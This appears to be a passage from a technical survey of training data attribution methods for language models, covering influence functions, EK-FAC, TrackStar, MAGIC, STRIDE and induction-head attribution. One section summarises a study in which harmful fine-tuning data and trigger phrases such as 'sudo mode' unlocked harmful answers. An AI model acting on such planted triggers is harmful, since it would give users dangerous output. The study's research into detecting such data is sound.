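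The mismatch can be divided into five parts. Retraining starts from the original initial weights, while the influence formula describes a small move away from the trained weights. Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones, but retraining does not. If the first run stopped before the loss reached its minimum, further training would change the model even with no example removed. The last two parts are approximation errors, because the formula replaces a curve with a straight line and the algorithm inverts the matrix only approximately. In every neural network tested, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch.

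They then defined a quantity that leaves those three out, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write θˢ for the weights at which training stopped, f for the network's output scores, and D for the Bregman divergence, a distance between two sets of output scores that comes from the loss function. The PBRF is the set of weights that minimises

(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

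The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. With cross-entropy, this amounts to training on the model's own predictions as labels. The second term raises or lowers the weight on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. When ε = 0, the minimum is θˢ, even if training stopped early.

On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, influence estimates had these correlations with the measured changes in test loss:

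| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, down to 0.52 for LeNet.

*Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped Gauss-Newton formula is the exact influence for the PBRF, so the agreement in the last column mainly shows that the straight-line estimate and the matrix inversion work well. It doesn't show that retraining the model will produce the predicted change.

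Grosse and colleagues also validated EK-FAC against the PBRF, on small networks and on an 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, in a fraction of the run time for repeated queries, and both did better than gradient dot products. For the language model, they could only approximate the PBRF, using many optimisation steps. These comparisons do not test whether the scores pick out the right data in controlled retraining.

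The PBRF suits forecasting because it can be centred on the untuned model. If we replace θˢ with θ₀ and z with the fine-tuning dataset, and sum over pretraining text, the objective describes a gentle fine-tuning run that preserves the model's general behaviour. Its first-order effect on m is proportional to −∇m(θ₀)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g, where g is the mean gradient of the fine-tuning data, and every term can be computed before training. The damping term λ would stand in for the length of the run, since, as Bae and colleagues note, stopping early has a similar effect to a distance penalty when the loss is quadratic. But they also found that the linear approximation's error rose sharply as they removed more examples, and a whole fine-tuning dataset is a far larger change than one example.

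### Tracing a fine-tuned model back to pretraining

If fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms formed during pretraining, it would help to know which pretraining text produced them. The ordinary influence function formula covers only one stage of training, but *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to two.

They needed a link between the two sets of weights. At a unique minimum of the fine-tuning loss, the tuned weights would not depend on their starting point, and no pretraining example could influence them. Bao and colleagues therefore treat fine-tuning as if it had included a penalty (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the pretrained weights. Up to a constant factor, the influence of a pretraining example z is then

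I(z) ∝ −∇m(θ₁)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L_pt(z, θ₀).

Read from right to left, the formula takes the example's gradient in pretraining, converts it into a shift of the pretrained weights, estimates how much of that shift remains after fine-tuning, and multiplies the result by the sensitivity of m. EK-FAC approximates both inverses. The formula assumes a penalty that the real fine-tuning runs did not include, but in the two pairs of models checked, the weights had moved by at most 8% of their original length.

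The method was tested by asking BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, factual questions such as where a person was born, and ranking sentences by their influence on the answer. With very light damping (10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸), the two-stage formula ranked sentences containing the fact higher than the one-stage formula, gradient similarity or keyword search did. With damping of 10⁻⁴, its advantage over the other gradient methods mostly disappeared. Even the best results were far from perfect retrieval.

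In a case study on the larger dolly-v2-3b, the model answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The most influential Wikipedia article stated that they are not a Chinese tradition and that a very similar cookie was made in Kyoto in the 19th century. A text can evidently influence an answer without supporting it.

Bao and colleagues also timed EK-FAC, but only for single-stage influence in a tiny language model, where they analysed about 1.6 million weights. They compared it with conjugate gradient, a slow iterative method for computing the same inverse, so the correlations below measure numerical accuracy, not agreement with retraining.

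| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradient | Preparation | Time to score 500 examples for one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP weights only | 0.523 | 1.14 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| Conjugate gradient | (reference) | none | 15 minutes |

EK-FAC takes longer to prepare than conjugate gradient takes to answer one query, but it is faster overall from the fifth query on. Bao and colleagues consider it acceptable to leave out the attention weights because they carried only 14.5% of the total influence. That figure measures influence on the loss on ordinary text. The share would probably be much larger if m were the patching effect of an attention head.

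### Gradient similarity and TrackStar

Gradient similarity omits the curvature and scores an example by the dot product of its gradient with that of m. This is the first-step forecast from earlier, applied to one example. It works at any set of weights but is noisy. When Grosse and colleagues ranked sequences this way, the top ones had no noticeable relation to the query.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, processed gradients so that they could search all 365 million passages in the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, which the optimiser already tracks during training. It then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection and downweights directions shared by all queries of the same type, such as those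 reflecting the question's wording. Finally, it scales every gradient to length one, so that the dot product of two gradients is their cosine similarity. The index of compressed gradients takes up 87 terabytes, but researchers can compute it once and reuse it for new queries.

Chang and colleagues tested the ranking by taking one more training step on a retrieved passage, starting from the final checkpoint, and measuring how the probability of the right answer changed. Passages ranked by the dot product raised that probability by 0.04% on average, even with the optimiser's correction. Scaling the gradients to length one increased the gain to 1.95%, and the full method increased it to 2.11%. Passages found by keyword search gave a gain of 0.83%, although they were much more likely to state the fact.

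This is a forecast, though only over one training step, because the gradients are computed before the step is taken. It supports the idea that gradients carry information about the effect of data that topic and wording miss. But scaling the gradients to length one discards the size of the effect, so TrackStar can rank examples but can't predict how far m will move. A gradient taken at the end of training can also miss data that mattered earlier. The researchers suspect that the most common facts were harder to trace because the model learned them early and their gradients had since shrunk.

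### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling methods avoid this problem by tracking an example's effect through training. Upweighting an example z at step k shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to −η∇L(z, θₖ). Each later step multiplies that shift by (I − ηH), where H is the Hessian at that step, so the shift shrinks quickly in high-curvature directions and persists in flat ones.

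If the curvature in some direction had a constant value h, then T equal pushes would add up to

(1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ) / h

times the gradient, where the exponent T is the number of steps. For a short run this is about ηT, the first-step forecast repeated T times. For a long run it approaches 1/h, the factor in the influence function. This is why dataset B overtakes dataset A only later in the run in the two-weight example.

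Exact unrolling needs the weights from every training step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced a less demanding approximation called SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically constant within each. They used six checkpoints and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that SOURCE treats gradients and curvature as independent of each other. SOURCE can account for early stopping, the choice of optimiser and multiple training stages.

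*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives every training example a weight wᵢ, normally 1, and computes the exact derivative of m with respect to all the weights by working backward through the training run. The method fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so its predictions are for one particular model, not the average over possible runs. Ilyas and Engstrom retrained a 2-billion-parameter language model without random 1% subsets of its instruction data, and the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97.

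Computing one such derivative takes about as much compute as the training run, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), and each new quantity m requires a separate derivative. But a single derivative predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data. The training process must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights doesn't change the derivative much. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the attributions depends on the recipe.

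MAGIC takes the derivative at w = 1, where the model has trained on all the data. At w = 0, plain gradient descent never leaves θ₀, and the same derivative reduces to the sum of first-step effects, which a forecaster can compute before training. The two estimates are slopes of the same curve at its two ends, and they differ to the extent that training changes the gradients. If the data order is unknown, even a perfect forecast of the average has irreducible error, because different orders produce different models.

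### Recovering influence from subsets

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) avoids parameter gradients of this kind. It draws overlapping random subsets of the training data and fits a small "steering operator" to a frozen model for each subset. The operator reads the activations of one layer and adds a correction to the model's output scores. It is trained to make the subset's text more probable without changing the model's predictions on other text. For a new query, the method measures how much each operator changes the loss.

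The researchers then assume that the effect of a subset is the sum of the effects of its examples, and that only a few examples matter for any one query. Under those assumptions, they can recover the individual effects from a limited number of subsets, much as a few group tests can identify a few infected people. If 50 of 11.4 million examples matter, their formula gives about 617 subsets, and they used 1,000.

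In tests on models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one GPU, compared with 52 hours for a gradient method, and scored higher. But its rank correlations with retraining were only 0.16 to 0.18. The operators' training objective uses no retrained models, although Dagli and colleagues describe the operators as fitted to the results of retraining. The objective relies on the assumption that making a subset more probable through a small add-on resembles training on it.

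The assumption that few examples matter is also doubtful for some behaviours. In Grosse and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12–52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. In a scan of millions of sequences, that 1% is tens of thousands of sequences rather than 50. Dagli and colleagues found concentrated influence in their datasets, so the degree of concentration may vary with the model and the query.

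STRIDE has a more basic limitation for predicting mechanisms. Its operator changes the output scores without changing the network's heads or features, so it can estimate effects on behaviour but not on internal quantities.

### Which methods can run before training

| Method | Main assumption | Main cost | Needs a completed run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Curvature is equal in all directions | One gradient per example | No |
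| EK-FAC influence | The change is small and layers do not interact | Fitting the factors, then one gradient per example | Yes as published, but can use θ₀ |
| Multi-stage influence | Tuned weights stay close to pretrained ones | Two sets of EK-FAC factors | Yes |
| TrackStar | The direction of a gradient matters more than its length | One pass over the data and a large index | Yes as published, but can use θ₀ |
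| SOURCE | Gradients and curvature are steady within segments | Curvature estimates at several checkpoints | Yes |
| MAGIC | Training is smooth and m responds linearly to data weights | About one training run per measured quantity | Yes |
| STRIDE | Effects add up and few examples matter | Fitting hundreds of operators | Not in principle, but predicts outputs only |

The multi-stage formula, SOURCE and MAGIC cannot forecast the effects of a fine-tuning run in advance, because they use weights that exist only after that run has begun or finished. Anyone who has the tuned model can measure m directly. All three methods could still help forecast the next run. For example, a developer who has tuned a model once could use MAGIC to predict how a mechanism would change if part of the dataset were left out, then check the prediction by retraining on the rest.

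## Controlled tests of whether influence estimates find the right data

An influence estimate can be numerically accurate and still rank irrelevant examples highest. To check for this, researchers need training data where they know which examples produced a behaviour, or can find out by retraining.

### Three sorting tasks from 2024

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on small datasets whose examples fell into known groups. For each test prompt, they ranked the training examples by influence and checked whether the top one came from the expected group.

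The researchers calculated influence using gradient dot products, LiSSA, and DataInf, an approximation for models tuned with LoRA. As a baseline they used RepSim, which ignores gradients and compares the model's internal representations of the training and test texts.

In one task, the researchers mixed 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones and looked for the harmful examples behind a harmful answer. A second task used sets of 1,000 examples in five or ten categories, such as emotions or types of arithmetic problem. In the third task, phrases such as "sudo mode" unlocked harmful answers, and the researchers looked for training examples with the same phrase. The table gives the percentage of Llama 2 test prompts for which the top example came from the right group.

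| Task | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 80 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
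| Five trigger phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

The result for 20 harmful examples among 250 is worse than chance, since a random pick would be right 8% of the time. Something other than relevance must have caused harmless examples to rank highest. One possible cause is gradient length, because a long gradient can have a large dot product with almost anything. Mistral did somewhat better on the same mixture, with 21.2% for gradient dot products and LiSSA.

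RepSim's lead shrinks when the test covers more than the top example. Among the 20 highest-ranked examples in the 250-example mixture, RepSim found 51.3% of the harmful ones for Llama 2. For Mistral, it found only 16.1%, compared with 10–11% for the influence methods.

The sorting tasks also differ in how well they establish the right answer. For the harmful data, retraining showed that the harmful examples as a group caused the change. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after training on harmless examples alone and with 90.48% after training on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. In the category task, Li and colleagues assumed that examples from the same category matter most, and partly checked this by fine-tuning new models on the top-ranked examples. RepSim's selections gave better models for emotions and sentence transformations, while all the methods did about equally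 well for arithmetic.

### Why the estimates failed

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results. The first is errors in the inverse Hessian. They argue that a LoRA model's Hessian has very low rank, so the curvature h is zero in nearly every direction and the damped factor 1/(h + λ) is nearly always 1/λ. That would explain why LiSSA hardly improved on gradient dot products.

Their evidence for this is a theorem and a simulation with random matrices, but the argument has a gap. Suppose λ is 0.1 and only one direction in a million has any curvature, with h = 10. The inverse Hessian then scales that direction by about 0.1 and every other direction by 10. If the training gradients point mostly along the curved direction, the inverse Hessian changes their scores a hundredfold. This is a realistic worry because, under the Gauss-Newton approximation, training gradients have no component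 in the flat directions.

Later work has reduced this source of error more than the others. MAGIC doesn't use the inverse Hessian, and on the language model where its predictions were nearly perfect, the earlier methods that Ilyas and Engstrom tested did no better than guessing. MAGIC's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, which *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces. One backward pass through training can compute the influence on any weighted mixture of quantities, so passes for a few well-chosen mixtures can approximate the influence on many individual quantities. The tests used an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

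The second reason is that the influence formula assumes training has reached a minimum, but fine-tuning may not converge. When Li and colleagues repeated the influence calculation at successive checkpoints, its accuracy remained poor and unstable, while RepSim's stayed high. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) relax the assumption in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They prove that influence functions approximate differentiation through the training run if training lasts long enough, even when the loss has many minima. This is less reassuring for fine-tuning, which is often short. Differentiating through the actual run avoids this problem because it does not require convergence.

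The third reason, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance, 0.13, whether the data was harmless or harmful, but the rate of harmful answers rose by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 with the harmful data.

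This comparison rules out distance as a measure of behavioural change, but it doesn't rule out influence functions, which take the dot product of the weight shift and ∇m and so depend on the shift's direction. If ∇m = (1, 0), the estimated change in m is 0.13 for a shift of (0.13, 0) and zero for a shift of (0, 0.13). The estimate can still be wrong because it assumes that m responds linearly, and m itself may be a poor measure of the behaviour. For example, the loss on one harmful answer may not reflect how readily the model gives harmful answers in general.

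### Removing a property and looking for it again

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to establish which data mattered. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every training sentence in which they could detect it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, starting from the same initial weights. If the full model preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect one and the filtered model did not, they attributed the difference to the removed sentences and tested whether influence scores would identify those sentences.

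They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and studied four grammatical properties:

- Existential "there" allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- Binding reflexives have to agree with their subject, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "herself".
- Wh-island effects concern word order in questions, such as "Which girls ran?" rather than "Which ran girls?".
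- Negative polarity items need a suitable context, as in "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore".

They also tested facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. Because their main corpus supported few of these facts, they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

The researchers compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. They scored each training sentence z by how much more it influenced the correct sentence s⁺ than the incorrect one s⁻:

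contrast(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻).

Subtracting the scores should cancel the influence of what the two sentences share. The researchers ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences for each query and counted how many of the top ten had the removed property. The baseline was BM25, a standard search method that scores texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Best influence method, top ten | BM25, top ten |
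|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | lower |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% | about the same |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% | lower |
| Binding reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, main corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | lower |

The grammar results are for the largest models, and guessing on the grammar test would give 50% accuracy. On the factual questions, a model had to rank the right answer first for all three phrasings, so guessing would almost never succeed.

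K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, so accounting for curvature did help. In a smaller comparison, the eigenvalue correction that distinguishes EK-FAC from K-FAC raised average precision only from 55.9% to 56.1%.

The highest score, 86%, comes from the least successful removal. The model trained without existential "there" still got 91.3% of the pairs right, and Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some sentences. They only scored pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so the 86% is based on at most 87 of the 1,000 pairs.

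Removing facts was harder still. The researchers deleted every sentence they found that named both entities, and sentences that named only one if that entity was rare enough, but accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. Only 52 facts in the main corpus and 261 in Wikipedia counted as recalled by the full model but not by the filtered one. Some answers improved after filtering; for example, removing Warsaw from the data made it easier for a model to choose Prague as the Czech capital.

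### Word matching and indirect evidence

BM25 gets a perfect score on reflexives mainly because of how the test is designed. The correct and incorrect sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting the incorrect sentence's score from the correct one's favours training sentences that contain "himself". Those sentences count as hits because they contain a reflexive, whether or not they taught the model about agreement. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" share "Paris", which cancels out, so a sentence about France scores about as high as one that also mentions Paris. Ranking by the correct sentence alone improved BM25 substantially.

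Influence rankings often included sentences that lacked the property but seemed relevant to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help because it also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For negative polarity items, some retrieved sentences had a negation without a polarity item, or a polarity item without a negation. Most of K-FAC's apparent misses on grammar were related sentences like these.

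Precision in the top ten may therefore understate how well influence scores identify useful data. But resemblance doesn't prove that a sentence helped, and Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the indirect examples. They cite Dai and colleagues, who concurrently ran a similar test on 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing the most influential sentences that the filters had missed lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so at least some indirect evidence affects learning.

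The case is weaker for facts. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten retrievals mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22% of the retrievals and overlap with these categories. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling of all gradients to length one, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. This scaling was introduced to stop large gradients from dominating the ranking, but it seems to have created a bias toward short texts.

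### The effect of one example depends on the seed

Even an exact leave-one-out effect describes only one training run. A run's random seed determines the order of the data and any random initial weights, and changing the seed can change the size or sign of an example's effect.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how often the effect stands out from this noise. They trained small image classifiers ten times with and without each training image, and took five checkpoints from each run. For every pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the true average were zero. When the runs started from different initial weights, the mean p-value was 0.331 for a set of 150 handwritten digits and 0.692 for a set of 500 photographs. Most effects were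 hard to distinguish from noise, but a few pairs had stable effects.

Fine-tuning runs share their pretrained weights, which should make the effects of training data more stable but does not guarantee it. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the initial weights fixed and only reshuffled the digits, the mean p-value for their smallest network fell to 0.025. For a vision transformer tuned with LoRA, however, it was 0.786, even though only the order of the data varied. These datasets are tiny, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

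In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) swapped two images of digits in the training order and left the rest of the order unchanged. An image that received a high influence score when it appeared early in training received a much lower one when it appeared later.

Averaging over seeds makes the estimates more stable but hides how much the effect varies between runs. In an example from Panda and colleagues, removing one data point always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The averages are equal, but someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a point in a toy regression task whose removal changed the average prediction modestly but made the runs disagree much more. They propose predicting the whole distribution of outcomes across runs, and a mechanism's strength could be forecast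 the same way.

### Two examples that each seem not to matter

Single-example scores can also miss what a group of examples does together. Suppose a mechanism's strength m depends on a single weight, and we set m equal to that weight. Each of c identical training examples pulls m towards 1, while the rest of the data pulls it weakly towards 0. The total loss is

½ c (m − 1)² + ½ (0.01) m²,

which has its minimum at m = c / (c + 0.01).

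| Copies in the training data | Strength m | Actual change from removal | Influence estimate of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.995 | | |
| One | 0.990 | −0.005 | −0.0025 |
| None | 0 | −0.995 | −0.005 |

Removing either copy alone has almost no effect because the other maintains the mechanism, but removing both destroys it. The influence function underestimates the effect of removing both because it adds two scores computed while both copies are present. At m = 0.995, each copy's gradient is −0.005, and dividing by the curvature of 2.01 gives an estimated change of −0.0025. The estimates for the two copies sum to −0.005, which is about 200 times too small.

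Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the general rule for linear regression. Let h be an example's leverage, which measures how strongly the model's prediction for that example depends on the example's own label. Removing all c copies has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. The ratio is always greater than c and has no upper limit as h approaches 1/c. In the example above h is 0.4975, which gives a ratio of 202.

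The effects of examples can also offset one another, so that removing two has less effect than removing one. Hu and colleagues show that choosing the examples with the largest individual effects can therefore fail to find the most influential group, even when every individual effect is exact. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes the same failure, in which ranking examples individually leaves out a member of the most influential set.

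*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for every pair of examples. The correction is based on the curvature of m and grows when two examples shift the weights in directions that affect m similarly. On six combinations of small models and datasets, the corrected scores matched retraining much better than plain sums did. The researchers also used them to choose instruction data for Llama 3.1 8B, where ordinary influence scores had selected worse data than random choice. The corrected scores gave the best results on five of seven tasks.

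However, the correction would not help with the two copies. The error comes from the straight-line estimate of how far the weights move, which the correction still uses. Since m equals the weight, m has no curvature and the correction is zero.

### Forecasting the effect of a whole corpus

Some of these problems become less serious when the goal is to predict the effect of an entire dataset. In the example with two copies, the untuned model is at m = 0, where each copy has a gradient of −1 because the model has not yet learned from either. The total gradient is −2 and the curvature is 2.01, so the forecast is a rise of 2/2.01 = 0.995, which is exactly right. Adding separate forecasts for the two copies would give 0.990 + 0.990 = 1.98, about twice the true value. A forecast for a corpus should therefore use the gradient and curvature of the whole corpus instead of adding separate forecasts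 for its examples.

A forecast of the total also doesn't need to identify the ten most important sentences. In most of Sindlinger and colleagues' comparisons, sentences with the removed property had a higher average contrast than other sentences, even where the top ten were mediocre. Random errors in individual scores tend to cancel in a sum of millions of scores, but biases, such as the extra weight on short fragments, do not. For reflexives, even the average favoured the wrong sentences in some K-FAC comparisons.

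Seed noise should matter less too, since a dataset usually changes a model far more than one example does. Data order is unlikely to explain the jump from 0.24% to about 90% harmful answers. Noise matters more when two datasets have similar effects, and a fair test of a forecast requires several training runs on each.

Indirect evidence remains a problem at every scale. Someone who estimated a corpus's effect by counting sentences with existential "there" would have expected the filtered model to lose the construction, but the model got 91.3% of the pairs right. A gradient forecast can in principle include the contribution of sentences that nobody thought to count. Both studies measured only outputs, so neither tested this on a mechanism. The method of Sindlinger and colleagues would also work for a head or a circuit, by training models with and without the suspected data and measuring the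 component in both.

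## Which data builds induction heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training text helps a small language model form an induction head, then retrained the model with that text removed or duplicated and tracked the head. Induction heads suit this experiment because researchers know what they do and can watch them form within roughly a thousand training steps.

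An induction head depends on a "previous-token head" in an earlier layer. When the text contains A followed by B, the previous-token head adds information about A to the activation at B. When A appears again, the induction head attends to the position that carries this information and raises the probability of B.

### Influence on a single head

Chen and colleagues apply the influence function to a score m for what the head does, and use only the head's own weights, here called c:

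I(z) = −∇_c m(θ)ᵀ H_c⁻¹ ∇_c L(z, θ).

As before, a positive value means that more weight on z should raise m. H_c is the curvature of the training loss with respect to the head's weights, and EK-FAC approximates its inverse. In Pythia-14M, the smallest model in the study, a head has only about 16,000 of the model's 14 million weights.

To compute m, the researchers run the model on artificial text in which a random block of tokens repeats. At each position t, the copy target yₜ is the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The head adds a vector rₜ to the activation, and the model's output matrix U turns activations into a score for every token, so the head's direct contribution to the copy target's score is

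rₜ · U[yₜ].

The score m sums this over positions and averages it over the artificial texts. For a previous-token head, m is the head's average attention to the preceding token in random text. The researchers also tried a simpler m for induction heads that measured only where the head attends, but it selected less effective training text.

The influence scores come from checkpoints saved while the head is forming. This avoids relying on an idle head, which gives gradient methods almost no signal, but it requires a training run in which the head has already formed, so the scores are retrospective. They also need to be checked by retraining, because the formula assumes the model is at a minimum and at these checkpoints it is far from one.

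### Retraining with text removed or duplicated

The retraining experiments used the four smallest Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For the 14M model, the researchers scored all 1,024,000 sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the top 100,000. One run ignored the gradients of these sequences, and another inserted extra copies of them at step 900, before the head formed. Control runs did the same with random sequences. For the other models, the researchers removed or duplicated roughly a tenth of the scored sequences.

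A prefix-matching score tracked the induction head's formation. It measures the average attention from a token to the one that followed its previous occurrence, on random sequences that repeat once. The score is about 0.1 before the head forms and 0.4–0.5 afterward.

Removing the high-influence text delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating it made them form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same amount of random text had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads. In a stricter control, adding text that matched the high-influence text in repeated token pairs and triples, entropy and domain was less effective than adding the high-influence text itself, so the influence scores capture more than a count of repetitions would.

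A higher attention score does not prove that the head affects the output, so the researchers built prompts in which a random triple A B C appears and A B returns later. They then switched off the head and measured how far the score for C fell. In Pythia-14M, this causal measure ranked the training runs in the same order as the prefix-matching score.

### Faster formation, similar final strength

Removing or duplicating text mainly changed when a head formed. The heads eventually reached similar scores in both cases. One reason is that no small set of examples is responsible for the head. The top 10% of sequences account for up to half of the total positive influence, so the rest of the data accounts for at least half.

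High-influence text was also spread evenly over the formation period. In the 14M model, Chen and colleagues replaced the high-influence sequences from steps 1,400–1,500 with high-influence sequences from earlier or later steps, and every replacement worked better than random text. The head's score still rose when they ignored a random 95% of the sequences during its formation. They conclude that the head develops through steady accumulation and that high-influence text speeds this up.

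A random 5% of the data has about the same mixture of text as the whole, so its average gradient points in much the same direction. This makes the result with 95% of the data masked less surprising. The result shows that the model doesn't need any particular sequences to form the head, but not that it could do so without repetitive text.

### Repetitive text and the heads it affects

Much of the most influential text looks like junk. It includes XML files with long, nearly identical blocks of encoded data, LaTeX, program code, database records and a string that just repeats "Aczg". A quality filter might well discard some of this text and so slow the formation of induction heads.

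The same text affects several heads. Chen and colleagues took the top 100,000 sequences for one induction head in the 14M model and scored them for every other head. The scores were about ten times as high for induction heads as for most of the rest. Retraining with text selected for one induction head also changed the other induction heads, so the data seems to promote induction wherever the model implements it.

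A single head is a risky target for a forecast. In the 14M model, no head's induction score changed by more than about 0.1, and most scores moved in the same direction. In the 160M model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, as though the heads had exchanged roles. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that the larger Pythia-410M spreads induction over more heads, each less specialised. Someone could correctly predict more induction in the whole model and still be wrong about a particular head, so a combined score over all the induction heads would be a better target.

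The formula also leaves out upstream effects. Text that strengthens a previous-token head can help an induction head form, but I(z) counts only changes to the induction head's own weights. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path but decided against it because the total would mix the effects on the two heads and add noise.

They also measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50 on WikiText-2. A more negative number means stronger in-context learning. Removing the high-influence text weakened in-context learning and the induction heads together, and duplicating that text strengthened both.

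The paper calls this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledges possible confounders. The training text affects every part of the network, so repetitive text could also improve the use of context through other components. Experiments by Crosbie and Shutova strengthen the case for induction heads. When they switched off these heads in trained models, the models learned less well from examples in the prompt.

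### Synthetic data from the smallest model

Chen and colleagues then tried to use the ranking to design training data that builds induction heads. They gave the 2,000 most influential sequences from the 14M model to the large language model DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 distinct patterns and wrote programs to generate text with those patterns. They added this text to the training data of all four models shortly before or during head formation, and measured the induction scores at the end of that period.

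| Model | Synthetic sequences added | Induction score without them | Induction score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| Pythia-70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Each gain is about 0.05. The gains probably reflect faster formation more than a lasting difference, since the heads end up at similar strength anyway. The additions did not noticeably affect general language modelling or factual recall.

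For the three larger models, this is close to a forecast, because the researchers chose the data using a different model and correctly predicted that it would raise the induction score. To time the additions, however, they needed to know roughly when each model forms its heads. Patterns taken from the 160M model itself raised its score only to 0.521, so in this one comparison, patterns from the smallest model worked better.

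Findings about which types of text are influential probably transfer between models better than a list of specific sequences does. *MathaMAGICal* trained small models on web text and arithmetic and computed how individual blocks of text influenced their loss. Block rankings from runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers correlated at 0.09 or less, but the same types of data stood out in each run. Chen and colleagues found that their rankings were stable across random seeds, but they describe this as a check on randomness in the attribution procedure, which is a weaker test than comparing separately trained models.

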